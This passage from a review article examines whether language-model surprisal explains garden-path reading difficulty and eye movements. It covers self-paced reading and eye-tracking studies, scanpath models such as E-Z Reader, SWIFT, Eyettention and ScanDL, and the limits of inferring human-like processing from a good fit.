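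| Missing object | Because the suspect changed the file *deserves* further investigation | Because the suspect changed, the file *deserves* further investigation |
| Missing "that" | The suspect showed the file *deserves* further investigation | The suspect showed that the file *deserves* further investigation |
| Object relative clause | The bus driver who *the kids followed* wondered | The bus driver who *followed the kids* wondered |
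| Distant attachment | Clyde bumped into the chauffeur of the CEOs who *is* reckless | Clyde bumped into the chauffeur of the CEO who *is* reckless |
| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors *stops* working | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctor *stops* working |

The first three are the classic garden-path constructions. In the reduced relative clause, readers think that the suspect sent the file, when somebody sent it to the suspect. Hale's "the horse raced past the barn fell" is another example of this type. In the other two, readers mistake "the file" for the thing the suspect changed or showed.

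### The first tests, with self-paced reading

*Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021) introduced the method that later studies have followed. These experiments mix difficult sentences with ordinary ones, called fillers. The researchers fit a regression model to the fillers alone to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. They then multiply this rate by the difference in surprisal between the difficult sentence and its control, and compare the result with the measured slowdown. According to surprisal theory, each bit adds the same amount of time in every sentence, so the rate from the fillers should also work for garden-path sentences.

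Van Schijndel and Linzen compared self-paced reading times with surprisal from two recurrent networks, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on soap-opera dialogue. Each bit of surprisal added about 2 milliseconds of reading time. Readers' average garden-path effect was 15 milliseconds for a missing "that", 22 for reduced relative clauses and 28 for missing objects. To explain the 28 milliseconds, the critical word would need 14 more bits of surprisal in the difficult sentence than in its control, but the networks' surprisals differed by much less.

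The networks could produce high surprisals, and regularly gave words in the fillers more than 18 bits. They also followed the garden-path reading, since they gave a low probability to a verb where the critical verb came. But they predicted slightly more difficulty for a missing "that" than for a missing object, while readers had more difficulty with the missing object. An error in the rate per bit can't explain this reversal, because changing the rate scales all the predictions by the same factor.

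Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 participants, using GPT-2 as well as a recurrent network. On the word after the critical one, where the effects were largest, readers slowed down by 202 milliseconds for reduced relative clauses, 150 for missing objects and 64 for a missing "that". GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of 7 milliseconds for the reduced relative clauses. Its predictions for the three constructions were also too similar to tell apart.

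These effects are much larger than those from 2021. Huang and colleagues think this is because each participant saw only four sentences of each type and had little chance to get used to them.

Two other results suggest that an improbable word doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Agreement errors slowed readers by only 57 milliseconds, even though "stops" can't follow "the doctors" under any analysis. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers attributed the error to a typo or their own faulty memory and had nothing to reanalyse. After reading that a girl "fed the lamb remained" calm, only 44% correctly answered that the girl had not fed the lamb. Many readers therefore slowed down without reaching the right interpretation.

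Self-paced reading can't show what people do when a sentence misleads them. Each word disappears when participants reveal the next, so they can't reread, and the single time recorded for each word combines recognising the word, noticing a problem and resolving it.

### Readers who go on and readers who go back

Timkey and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 368 readers at four American universities. Each person read 52 test sentences and 40 fillers from the Provo corpus. They compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisals from language models of several designs, including GPT-2 and eight sizes of Pythia at 19 stages of training. As in the earlier studies, they fitted the regression models only on the fillers, with word length, frequency and position as controls.

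The hiker example shows how their split by eye direction works. The first reader's jump back from "was" would count towards the rate of regressive saccades. The 240 milliseconds before the jump would count towards gaze duration before a regressive saccade, and the full 810 milliseconds towards go-past time with rereading. Forward reading time would include only the second reader's 220 milliseconds, because that reader went straight on.

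The table shows the garden-path effects averaged over the three classic constructions, along with the closest prediction from any model in the main comparison.

| Measure | Word | Readers | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | critical | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Forward reading time | next | +16 ms | +12 ms |
| Rate of regressive saccades | critical | +92% | +8% |
| Rate of regressive saccades | next | +102% | +21% |
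| Go-past time with rereading | critical | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| Go-past time with rereading | next | +584 ms | +29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the slowdown about right when readers went straight on. When they went back to earlier words, it predicted less than a tenth of the extra go-past time on the critical word and a twentieth on the next word. It also failed to predict how often they went back. Before going back, readers looked at the critical word for 51 milliseconds longer than in the control sentence, but the largest increase predicted from surprisal was 6 milliseconds.

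Object relative clauses gave a similar result. Forward reading of "the" in "the kids followed" took 17 milliseconds longer, compared with a predicted 14, but regressive saccades from that word rose by 109%, compared with a predicted rise of at most 36%.

In forward reading, GPT-2's predictions match readers' slowdowns less closely than the averages suggest. The credible interval for the 17-millisecond slowdown runs from 6 to 27, so the true effect could be more than twice the prediction. On the word after the critical one in reduced relative clauses, readers slowed by 33 milliseconds, while GPT-2 predicted 11. Splitting the readings by direction also sorts them by how the reader responded to the sentence. The forward readings probably include many in which the reader never fell for the misreading or never noticed the problem, so they are a weak test of whether surprisal predicts the slowdown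 from giving up an interpretation.

Surprisal fails much more clearly to predict rereading than forward reading. It often predicted larger effects in forward reading than in go-past times, which include rereading, whereas readers showed the opposite pattern. The contrast is therefore not explained by small effects being easier to match.

### How many bits it would take

Timkey and colleagues also worked out how large the surprisals would have to be. They made two assumptions in favour of surprisal theory. For the effect of each bit on go-past time they took 12.4 milliseconds, the top of the plausible range for the model with the largest effect. For the garden-path effect on the word after the critical one, they took the bottom of its range, 419 milliseconds:

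419 ms ÷ 12.4 ms per bit ≈ 34 bits

The critical word would therefore have to be about 17 billion (2³⁴) times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in its control. The highest surprisal this model gave any word in the test sentences was 25 bits. Even if a word's surprisal rose from 0 to 25 bits, the predicted slowdown would be only 25 × 12.4 = 310 milliseconds.

The interval they report elsewhere for this effect starts at 441 milliseconds, which would require a surprisal difference of nearly 36 bits. The argument is less decisive for the critical word itself, where the effect could be as small as 218 milliseconds. That would require about 18 bits, which is within the range of the models' surprisals. But the actual differences are much smaller. For reduced relative clauses, GPT-2's surprisal is only about 4 bits higher than in the controls.

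The calculation assumes a linear relation between surprisal and reading time, so Timkey and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the shape of that relation. They compared critical words in garden-path sentences with filler words that had about the same surprisal and position. After words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, the average go-past time with rereading was 802 milliseconds in the fillers and 1,840 milliseconds in the garden-path sentences.

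Readers did more rereading in garden-path sentences than in filler sentences at similar surprisals. A function that turns surprisal into reading time gives similar times for similar surprisals, so if it fits the fillers, it predicts too little rereading in garden-path sentences. This was true over the whole range of surprisals compared, so no monotonic function (one that never falls as surprisal rises) can fit both. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the result.

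### Larger models, worse memories and explicit syntax

Timkey and colleagues found that language models with more parameters or more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, which widened the mismatch with human reading. They also doubt that surprisal from inner layers would help predict rereading, since early layers mainly improve the fit to early eye-movement measures.

Timkey and colleagues tested whether the models retain too much of the context. Versions that randomly lose parts of it did no better. Huang and colleagues had expected this, since a reader with an imperfect memory of "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" might assume that there had been a comma after "attacked", which would make "remained" easier to read.

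People may also keep fewer analyses of a sentence in mind than a language model does. If a reader has dropped the right analysis before reaching the critical word, that word should be far more surprising. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this on the self-paced reading data from Huang and colleagues. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's words together with its grammatical structure, and varied the maximum number of analyses the models could keep from 1 to 1,000.

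Models that kept 2 to 10 analyses of a sentence generally predicted larger garden-path effects than models that kept hundreds. Models that kept only one predicted the smallest effects, because they also analysed the control sentences badly and gave the critical word a low probability in both types of sentence. Small limits improved predictions for garden-path sentences but worsened predictions of reading times in the filler sentences, so a single fixed limit can't explain the results for both.

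In the most extreme test, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen removed every correct analysis by hand, leaving the model with only the misreading. The predicted slowdowns were still far too small. The model gives the critical word too high a probability even under the misreading, where the word is ungrammatical, so the problem is not which analyses the model keeps.

In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) gave the predictability of a word's grammatical role more weight than the predictability of the word itself. This brought the predicted slowdowns somewhat closer to those of readers, but they were still much too small.

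### Two stages of reading

Timkey and colleagues conclude that reading has two stages. In the first, readers recognise each word and usually fit it into the sentence without trouble, and surprisal predicts how long this takes. In the second, which begins when a word doesn't fit, they look for the error and repair it, often by rereading. The second stage occurs only some of the time, so the large average slowdown on garden-path sentences comes from a minority of very slow readings.

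The data don't settle whether surprisal in the first stage reflects only the effort of recognising an unexpected word or also the effort of successfully fitting it into the sentence. The study also has no model that predicts how long the repair in the second stage should take. The evidence for that stage is mostly that surprisal underpredicts the slowdown, and that it does so where readers go back to earlier words.

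### A model trained to be surprised

The strongest reply on behalf of surprisal theory is that the language models have the wrong probabilities. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) tried to build a model with the right ones. They trained GPT-2 further on the garden-path sentences from Huang and colleagues so that reading times predicted from its surprisal came closer to the real self-paced times. They then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. The table shows how much of the readers' slowdown on the word after the critical one the smallest GPT-2 predicted.

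| Construction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative clause | 7% | 73% |
| Missing object | 15% | 73% |
| Missing "that" | 19% | 83% |

The trained model also put the three constructions in the right order of difficulty and predicted reading times in three collections of ordinary text better than before. Training on one construction improved its predictions for the other two, so it had learned more than a separate rule for each. However, it became worse at predicting text, and its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80.

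Yoshida and colleagues checked whether this method could make surprisal fit anything by training models on object relative clauses, where many researchers attribute the difficulty at the verb to memory. The best model then predicted only 22% of the slowdown, and the fit to ordinary text mostly got worse.

The result shows that a language model with suitable probabilities can exist. It is much weaker evidence that readers have those probabilities, because the model learned them from the slowdowns they are supposed to explain. If part of a slowdown comes from repairing a misreading, training will turn that extra time into surprisal too. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute if researchers can train a model in any way they like. They suggest restricting the training, for instance to the amount and kind of text a person encounters, or requiring evidence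 that the brain represents the competing analyses.

Another problem appears in eye movements but not in self-paced reading. To raise the predicted effect on go-past time from 29 to 313 milliseconds, the difference in surprisal would have to be about 11 times as large. At the rate for forward reading, the same change would raise the predicted slowdown there from 12 to roughly 130 milliseconds, but readers slowed by only 17. Higher surprisals alone therefore can't fit both go-past time and forward reading. Yoshida and colleagues did not test their model on eye movements.

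Another response, proposed in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026), is to measure only the change in the grammatical structure the reader expects. In Levy's derivation, surprisal measures the change in everything the reader expects, including the words. (Hale also proposed surprisal theory.) "The dog chased the table" ends in a more surprising word than "The dog chased the cat", but the structure is equally expected in both. In "The old man the boat", the second "the" is a very common word, yet it forces the reader to reinterpret "man" as a verb.

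Zhou and colleagues used a parser that assigns probabilities to all possible structures of the sentence before and after each word. They report that the size of the change in these probabilities fits reading times in garden-path sentences better than surprisal does. The change measured by ordinary relative entropy can never be larger than surprisal from the same model, so they also tried related measures that can give more weight to a shift from one strongly favoured structure to another.

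### When a misleading context makes reading easier

Garden-path sentences mislead readers and then slow them down. Other texts mislead readers into missing an error, and here surprisal does follow the eyes. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied coherence illusions, in which a story seems to make sense because a word in it matches something mentioned earlier. They used short Dutch stories from earlier eye-tracking experiments. In one, Megan finds a bowl of fruit, and the last sentence says that the next morning she "again" ate an apple. Four versions differ in what came before:

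| Megan ate | She did not eat | Does "again" make sense? | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | yes | lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | yes | second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | no | second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | no | highest |

The third version produces the illusion. Megan has not eaten an apple before, but the story has mentioned one. All ten language models, six trained for Dutch and four multilingual, gave "apple" a lower surprisal in this version than in the fourth, where no apple appears.

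Readers behaved similarly, reading the critical words faster when the distracting fruit matched, whether or not the story made sense. Takmaz and colleagues compared two of the Dutch models with the eye movements, and surprisal from both predicted first fixation duration, gaze duration and total reading time. An effect on the first fixation suggests that the illusion begins early and doesn't come only from rereading.

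Language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the text, relevant or not, and people read a word more easily when they have just seen it. Repetition alone could therefore produce this pattern in both models and people, even if neither followed the story. However, the models' higher surprisal when Megan had eaten a pear shows that their predictions depended partly on who ate what.

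This test is also easier than the garden-path test that surprisal failed, because Takmaz and colleagues fitted the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal to the test stories themselves. Estimating that number from ordinary Dutch sentences would show whether surprisal also predicts the size of the illusion.

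## Predicting the whole path of the eyes

A language model gives each word a probability, but it doesn't predict where a reader will look. It receives the whole context at once, with every token equally clear, while a reader sees only a few letters sharply and must keep choosing where to look next. To predict a scanpath, the full sequence of a reader's eye movements, researchers have to add a component that determines when the eyes move and where they land. Psychologists wrote the first eye-control models by hand, while newer ones learn from eye-movement recordings or from practice at a reading task.

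### Two models built from theories of reading

E-Z Reader and SWIFT have been the most influential eye-control models for about two decades. *Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding et al., 2026) compares how the two models work.

In E-Z Reader, attention is on one word at a time. The model first checks whether the word looks familiar, which takes less time if the word is frequent or predictable. When the check finishes, the model starts programming a saccade to the next word. Attention moves on only after the model finishes recognising the current word. Because a saccade takes time to program, attention often reaches the next word before the eye does, which gives the reader a preview. If a later stage can't fit a word into the sentence, it can hold the eye in place or send it back.

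In SWIFT, attention covers several words at once and is strongest at the point of fixation. An internal timer starts the saccades, and difficult words slow the timer down. The model picks the next target at random, favouring the words with the highest activation. Frequency and predictability affect how quickly the model processes each word, so they influence when and where the eye moves.

The two models explain differently why the reader of "The hiker found the dog was friendly" skips the second "the". In E-Z Reader, attention moves to "the" while the eye is still on "found". If the familiarity check on "the" finishes early enough, the model cancels the saccade to it and programs one to "dog" instead. In SWIFT, "the" needs little processing, so it is likely to lose the competition to "dog".

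Either model can use predictability values from people's guesses or from a language model. The language model supplies one number per word, and the rest of each model's behaviour comes from assumptions about vision, attention and motor control.

### Comparing two scanpaths

A common way to compare scanpaths is edit distance, the smallest number of fixations that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. Researchers divide it by the length of the longer scanpath, so 0 means the two are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common.

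If we number the words of the hiker sentence from 1 to 7, the first reader's scanpath is 2 3 5 6 3 5 6 7. The second reader, who didn't go back, might have produced 2 3 5 6 7. Removing three fixations from the first scanpath gives the second, so the distance is 3/8 = 0.375. A model that fixates every word once, in order, is four edits from the first scanpath, a distance of 4/8 = 0.5. That is a respectable score, even though this model never skips a word or looks back.

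Edit distance does not account for how long each fixation lasts, and it penalizes a miss of one word as much as a miss of six. Another measure, MultiMatch, separately compares the positions and durations of fixations and the shape, length and direction of saccades. However, both 2023 papers discussed below cite work in which incorrect models scored higher on MultiMatch than the model that had generated the data.

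Researchers can instead score each fixation by its likelihood. They give the model the reader's real scanpath so far and record the probability it assigns to the word the reader fixates next. Suppose that after the first visit to "was", a model gives "friendly" a probability of 1/2 and "found" a probability of 1/8. The surprisal of the next fixation is 1 bit if the reader goes on to "friendly" and 3 bits if the reader goes back to "found". A lower average surprisal is better. A model can score well on readers who behave differently from one another, as long as its probabilities match how often they make each move. The score also counts an early mistake only once, because each prediction starts from the real scanpath.

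Human readers have no likelihood score because they produce scanpaths, not probabilities. Comparisons with human agreement therefore use edit distance or MultiMatch.

### Models trained on recordings

*Eyettention* (Deng, Reich and colleagues, 2023) presents a neural network trained to predict the next fixation. One part processes the sentence with BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, and adds the length of each word. Another part processes the fixations so far, with their durations and landing positions. The network then combines the two, using only the words near the current fixation, and assigns a probability to every possible jump forwards or backwards.

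The table shows results for new readers and new sentences from CELER, the corpus of single English sentences. "Typical jumps" draws the length of each saccade from those in the training data, without using the text. Nilsson and Nivre's 2011 model is a logistic regression with hand-picked features such as word length, frequency, surprisal and the length of earlier saccades.

| | Next fixation (bits) | Edit distance |
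|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 5.49 | 0.781 |
| Typical jumps | 2.95 | 0.665 |
| E-Z Reader | – | 0.649 |
| SWIFT | 2.75 | 0.627 |
| Nilsson and Nivre | 2.38 | 0.595 |
| Eyettention | 2.30 | 0.568 |
| Another human reader | – | 0.542 |

An even guess among 45 jumps gives each a probability of about 2%. Eyettention's score corresponds to a typical probability of about 20% for the word the reader fixated next, compared with 19% for Nilsson and Nivre's model and 13% for a guess based only on how far eyes usually jump. Most of the improvement over an even guess comes from knowing those usual distances. In English, BERT and the neural network together add little to what the hand-picked features achieve. They add more on Chinese sentences, where Eyettention scores 1.84 bits and Nilsson and Nivre's model scores 2.09.

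*ScanDL* (Bolliger, Reich and colleagues, 2023) generates the whole scanpath at once. It uses a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and removes it in 2,000 steps, guided by the sentence, until a sequence of word positions remains. BERT again supplies the word representations. On new readers and sentences from CELER, ScanDL's scanpaths had an average edit distance of 0.515 from real ones, compared with 0.538 between two people reading the same sentence.

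Bolliger, Reich and colleagues conclude that ScanDL has learned to imitate an average reader, so this result doesn't mean that it reads more like a person than people do. A typical scanpath tends to be closer to a random reader's scanpath than a second reader's is, just as the average height of a group tends to be closer to a random member's height than a second member's is. ScanDL did best on short scanpaths with few regressive saccades. When the researchers trained it on CELER and tested it on ZuCo, a corpus from another laboratory, it only equalled human agreement (0.647 against 0.646).

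The original ScanDL predicts where fixations fall but not how long they last. *ScanDL 2.0* (Bolliger, Reich and Jäger, 2025) added a separate module for durations and reported better results than earlier generators. DiLi-Lab's released code takes plain text and returns the fixated words in order, with a duration for each. It has a version for single sentences, trained on CELER, and one for paragraphs, trained on EMTeC.

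Eyettention II, from June 2026, extends Eyettention in a similar way. It chooses a word, then a landing position within the word, and then a duration. Its language model, either BERT or its successor RoBERTa, stays frozen, and training adjusts only the 3.7 million parameters around it. The table compares the BERT version with the original Eyettention. Deng, Ding and colleagues added a constant landing position and duration to the original, both averages from the training data. The test again uses new readers and new sentences from CELER.

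| | Eyettention with constants | Eyettention II | Another human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next fixation (bits, lower is better) | 2.20 | 2.07 | – |
| Error in fixation duration | 67.9 ms | 64.9 ms | – |
| Error in landing position (share of word) | 0.241 | 0.201 | – |
| MultiMatch, position (higher is better) | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.855 |
| MultiMatch, duration (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.769 | 0.686 |

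Eyettention II predicts fixation durations only 3 milliseconds better than a model that gives every fixation the same length. On the duration part of MultiMatch, that constant-length model scores higher than another human reader does. A model can therefore score "above human" on this measure without learning anything about which words take longer.

The score for position has a similar weakness. Deng, Ding and colleagues got the best English results by making Eyettention II choose the most probable next word almost every time. More random choices gave more varied scanpaths, which were less similar to any particular reader's. The researchers warn that using the model to plan an experiment could underestimate how many readers it needs, because real readers vary more than the model's scanpaths do.

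Telling the model who is reading, through a short list of learned numbers for each reader, improved its score for known readers on new sentences from 2.11 to 1.99 bits. That gain is nearly as large as the one from Eyettention to Eyettention II.

A model can also get excellent scores without seeing the text. Sood, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *ScanEZ*, gave a network only the screen positions and durations of fixations. They trained it first on scanpaths simulated with E-Z Reader and then on human ones. They report an edit distance of 0.421 on CELER, better than Eyettention and far better than human agreement. The comparison may not be fair, because ScanEZ learns to fill in hidden fixations from the ones around them, including later ones, while Eyettention has only the earlier ones. If the fixations just before and after a hidden one are on "found" and "was", the hidden one is fairly easy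 to guess.

### Learning to read for a goal

The models above learn to copy human scanpaths. Another approach is to train a model on a reading task and see which eye movements it develops. Hahn and Keller's 2016 neural attention tradeoff model has one part that chooses which words to fixate and another that reconstructs the sentence from those words. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises each fixation, which favours skipping words that are easy to fill in from context. The model needs no eye recordings, but it can only fixate or skip each word, so it can't look back. It also predicts human fixations less well than models trained on recordings, according to Deng, Reich and colleagues.

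*The emergence of adaptive eye movement control in reading* (Reichle, Liu and Laurent) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The goal was to identify words quickly within the known limits of vision and attention. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extended the goal to understanding a whole text. *Nature Human Behaviour* published this second paper in August 2026, but the figures here come from the March preprint.

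Their reader has three controllers, which they trained separately:

- The word controller decides which letters to look at. It sees eight letters clearly and keeps up to five candidate words in mind. It starts from each word's frequency or its probability according to GPT-2, and updates the candidates as it sees more letters. A correct identification earns 100 points, a wrong one loses 100, and each fixation costs 0.1.
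- The sentence controller decides whether to move to the next word, skip it, go back or stop. It previews two letters of the next word and combines them with a language model's prediction. It also keeps a score for how well the words so far fit together.
- The text controller decides whether to read on or return to an earlier sentence, using a limited memory of what the text has said.

Suppose the sentence controller is on "found" and previews "th", the start of the next word. If the language model also gives "the" a high probability, fixating the word would add little information, so skipping it saves time at little risk. If "was" then lowers the score for how well the sentence fits together, going back may raise the score by more than the penalty for the extra movement.

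The table compares the size of several effects in human readers and in the simulation. Predictability is on a log-odds scale, and "returning" means fixating a word again after the eye has moved past it.

| Effect | Readers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, per extra letter | +13.9 ms | +14.0 ms |
| Gaze duration, per unit of log frequency | −14.0 ms | −16.3 ms |
| Gaze duration, per unit of predictability | −7.8 ms | −21.7 ms |
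| Chance of skipping, per extra letter | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chance of skipping, per unit of log frequency | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Chance of skipping, per unit of predictability | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Chance of returning, per unit of word difficulty | +0.21 | +0.29 |

All the simulated effects go in the same direction as the human ones, and several are close in size. The worst match for gaze duration is the effect of predictability, which depends most directly on the language model. Predictability shortens simulated gaze durations nearly three times as much as human ones.

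Bai and colleagues also recorded people reading short texts with a limit of 30, 60 or 90 seconds, and analysed data from 32 of the 39 participants. Readers skipped 39% of words with the 30-second limit and 31% with the 90-second limit. Between the same two limits, the rate of going back rose from 0.32 to 0.59, and correct answers rose from 59% to 83%. The simulated reader's behaviour changed in the same directions. When the researchers gave it unlimited memory, it read faster, went back less and remembered more than people do. When they gave most of the weight to immediate rewards, it got stuck near the beginning of the text.

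They trained the controllers without human eye movements, a point they stress, but afterwards adjusted several settings to make the simulation match people. They used gaze durations to fit the time per bit of information, skipping and returning rates to fit the penalty for going back, and the time-pressure data to fit four more settings. The close match in the size of these effects is therefore partly a result of fitting. Their check against a French study of reading under time pressure is more independent, though it compares only the directions of the effects.

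### What sends the eye back

Some regressive saccades correct a jump that landed slightly too far. Researchers have two main explanations for the others. On the reactivation account, readers return to an earlier word because they need it to understand the current one and their memory of it has faded. On the reanalysis account, they return because the current word clashes with what they thought they had read.

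In 2024, Wilcox, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell used language models to tell these accounts apart. They measured the pointwise mutual information of two words, which is how much more or less likely one becomes when the other is present:

pmi(a, b) = log₂ [P(b | a) / P(b)]

Suppose that "barked" has a probability of 1/256 in general and 1/32 when the sentence contains "dog". The pmi is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the probability of "purred" drops from 1/256 to 1/1,024 when the sentence contains "dog", the pmi is −2 bits. Reactivation predicts jumps between associated words, such as from "barked" back to "dog". Reanalysis predicts jumps between words that don't go together, such as from "purred" back to "dog", as the reader checks whether the earlier word was really "cat".

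They also averaged over the words the earlier word could have been, to allow for readers who aren't sure what it was, perhaps because they skipped it. In English and several other languages, positive pmi helped predict where readers jumped back to, but negative pmi did not, which supports reactivation. Unlike the attention weights that Gao and colleagues used for the same kind of jump, pmi depends only on the model's probabilities.

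The result is about ordinary text, where readers rarely misunderstand a sentence badly enough to need to reanalyse it. Negative pmi may also miss many cases of reanalysis. In the hiker sentence, "was" sends the reader back to "found", but it clashes with the structure the reader had built, not with the word "found" itself. Reactivation could therefore explain most of the longer jumps in a newspaper article, and reanalysis could explain most of those in a garden-path experiment, where readers go back from the critical word about twice as often as in the control sentences.

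Newer eye-control models contain parts of both explanations. Deng, Ding and colleagues describe SEAM, which combines SWIFT with a theory of memory. When a verb requires the reader to retrieve its subject, similar nouns interfere, which can slow the eye or send it back. In Bai and colleagues' simulation, a poor fit between words makes going back worthwhile, which is closer to reanalysis. But its sentence controller has only one action for going back and doesn't choose a target word, so the simulation explains when readers look back within a sentence much better than where they land.

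*A Spatio-Temporal Point Process for Fine-Grained Modeling of Reading Behavior* (2025) predicts both forward and regressive saccades without a theory of either. In its model, each fixation temporarily raises the chance of another one nearby, and the strength and location of this effect are estimated from the recordings. Adding surprisal only marginally improved the model's predictions of fixation durations.

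### How much credit the language model deserves

An accurately predicted scanpath is mostly evidence for the model's eye-control part and the recordings used to train that part. The clearest sign comes from Deng, Ding and colleagues, who tested Eyettention II on another laboratory's data. Its predictions of fixation durations in ZuCo were off by 75 milliseconds on average when it was trained on CELER, and by 36 when it was trained on ZuCo itself. The language model inside was frozen, and therefore identical, both times, so the difference came from what the rest of the network had learned about particular readers, screens and texts.

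ScanDL and Eyettention both predict eye movements less accurately without the text. When the sentence was removed, ScanDL's edit distance rose from 0.515 to 0.667, about the same as drawing typical jumps at random. But this also removed the number of words and their lengths, which any model of eye movements would need. Removing the part of Eyettention that processes the sentence raised its score from 2.30 to 2.63 bits, but this too removed more than BERT. Removing word length alone raised it to 2.40. Neither study replaced BERT with a plain list of word lengths and frequencies, which would show how much BERT's use of context contributes. Nilsson and Nivre's model scored 2.38 bits, which suggests that context may not add much in English.

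Comparisons of language models are more informative when the eye-control part stays the same. Deng, Ding and colleagues ran Eyettention II with versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 that had 110 million to 7 billion parameters. In each family tested in several sizes, the smaller versions predicted scanpaths better. This resembles inverse scaling for surprisal, but the cause may be different, because larger models produce longer vectors, which are harder to learn from with recordings of only 69 readers.

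GPT-2 generally did worse than BERT and RoBERTa models of similar size. Deng, Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT and RoBERTa use the words on both sides of each word. If so, they do better by using words the reader hasn't reached yet. In the hiker sentence, BERT's vector for "dog" already reflects "was friendly", which comes later. GPT-2's vector for "dog" reflects only the words up to that point, which are all the reader has seen apart from a short preview of what follows.

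## What a match with reading data can and cannot show

Suppose a language model's surprisal predicts reading times well. Anyone who concludes that the model processes language as people do is accepting four claims:

1. The model's surprisal improves the prediction of reading times.
2. It does so because it tracks the effort of processing the words, and not something else that affects the eyes.
3. The model's probabilities are therefore close to readers' own expectations.
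4. The model arrives at its probabilities in the way readers arrive at their expectations.

Many experiments in more than ten languages support the first claim. Each of the other claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) make part of the argument explicit, reasoning that getting a model to predict reading data better will also make it more closely resemble the language model in a person's head.

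### Other influences on reading times

How long the eye stays on a word also depends on how clearly the reader saw it and how long the next saccade takes to program. Factors unrelated to surprisal only add noise, which lowers all models' scores, and the baseline accounts for much of the effect of word length and frequency. Factors that correlate with surprisal and are missing from the baseline are a more serious problem. For instance, very long words may take disproportionately long to read. If the baseline includes only a linear effect of length, surprisal gets credit for part of that extra time.

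Motor control also limits what we can learn from reading times. If Michaelov and Levy are right about the timing of saccades, readers often have to start leaving a word before they have worked out how it fits the sentence. A model could then match first-pass times well without providing much evidence about how people understand sentences.

A language model can seem to match reading data even when the data are misaligned, as an error in a popular dataset shows. In May 2025, the maintainers of Natural Stories announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were off by one word. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) report in *Surprisal is Not a Theory* that more than 120 papers cite the corpus. They argue that researchers should not only rerun their analyses but also ask what they had been measuring if surprisal seemed to predict the effort of reading a word when the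 times belonged to its neighbour.

Spillover, which is common in self-paced reading, is probably part of the reason the shifted reading times still correlated with surprisal. Neighbouring words also share a context, which would have the same effect. If so, the success of those analyses was weaker evidence about individual words than it seemed. Oh and Schuler's comparison of 17 transformers and Kuribayashi and colleagues' study of instruction tuning both used Natural Stories before it was corrected, but their eye-tracking results don't depend on that corpus.

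### Shared text statistics

A model's predictions may also match reading data simply because the model and the reader have both learned which words tend to occur together. Predictions based on short word sequences fit reading times closely, which is some evidence for this.

One reply is that tracking the statistics of short word sequences may be part of how people read. Michaelov and Levy note that recurrent networks, transformers and other modern language models learn these sequences, and suggest that it may be rational for any system that predicts words to do so. It is therefore plausible that readers do too. But if every good predictor learns these patterns, finding them in both a model and a reader is weak evidence that the two are alike in other ways.

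Words that are predictable from text but not to most readers are more informative. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) uses the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A large model has probably memorized this fact, so it can easily predict "Tupelo". Many readers never knew it or have forgotten it. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many.

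A reader who doesn't know which city a sentence will name still expects a city, so "Memphis" and "Tupelo" may both be fairly easy to read. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the word that came next. Oh and Linzen therefore hypothesize that models concentrate more of their probability on one word than people do.

Researchers can make a model's predictions less concentrated without retraining it. They divide the scores for all possible next words by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In the earlier example, scores of 5 for "Presley" and 0 for "will" gave "Presley" a probability of 99.3%. With a temperature of 2.5, the scores become 2 and 0, and the probability drops to 88%. Oh and Linzen cite work in which raising the temperature improved the fit to human data. The model processes the sentence as before, so the improvement can't mean its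 processing has become more human-like.

### Different mechanisms with similar fits

In *Revenge of the Fallen?*, Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared three kinds of language model that handle context differently. Pythia is a transformer and has access to every earlier word in its context window. RWKV and Mamba are newer recurrent designs, which compress everything so far into a fixed-size memory, updated with each word. People also forget the exact wording of what they read, so one might expect the recurrent models to match human readers better.

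All 14 models were trained on the same text and had between about 130 million and 3 billion parameters. The recurrent models fit the human data about as well as the transformers, though the transformers fit slightly better on the two eye-tracking corpora, Dundee and Provo. A model's size generally mattered more than its design. A good fit to eye movements is therefore poor evidence for either kind of memory.

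Buxó-Lugo and colleagues looked inside GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, three models of similar size. They first compared the models' probabilities with people's guesses for the missing last words of 3,085 sentences. At the last layer, Pythia's and GPT-2's probabilities correlated at 0.92 with each other. Pythia's correlated most strongly with the human guesses, at 0.45.

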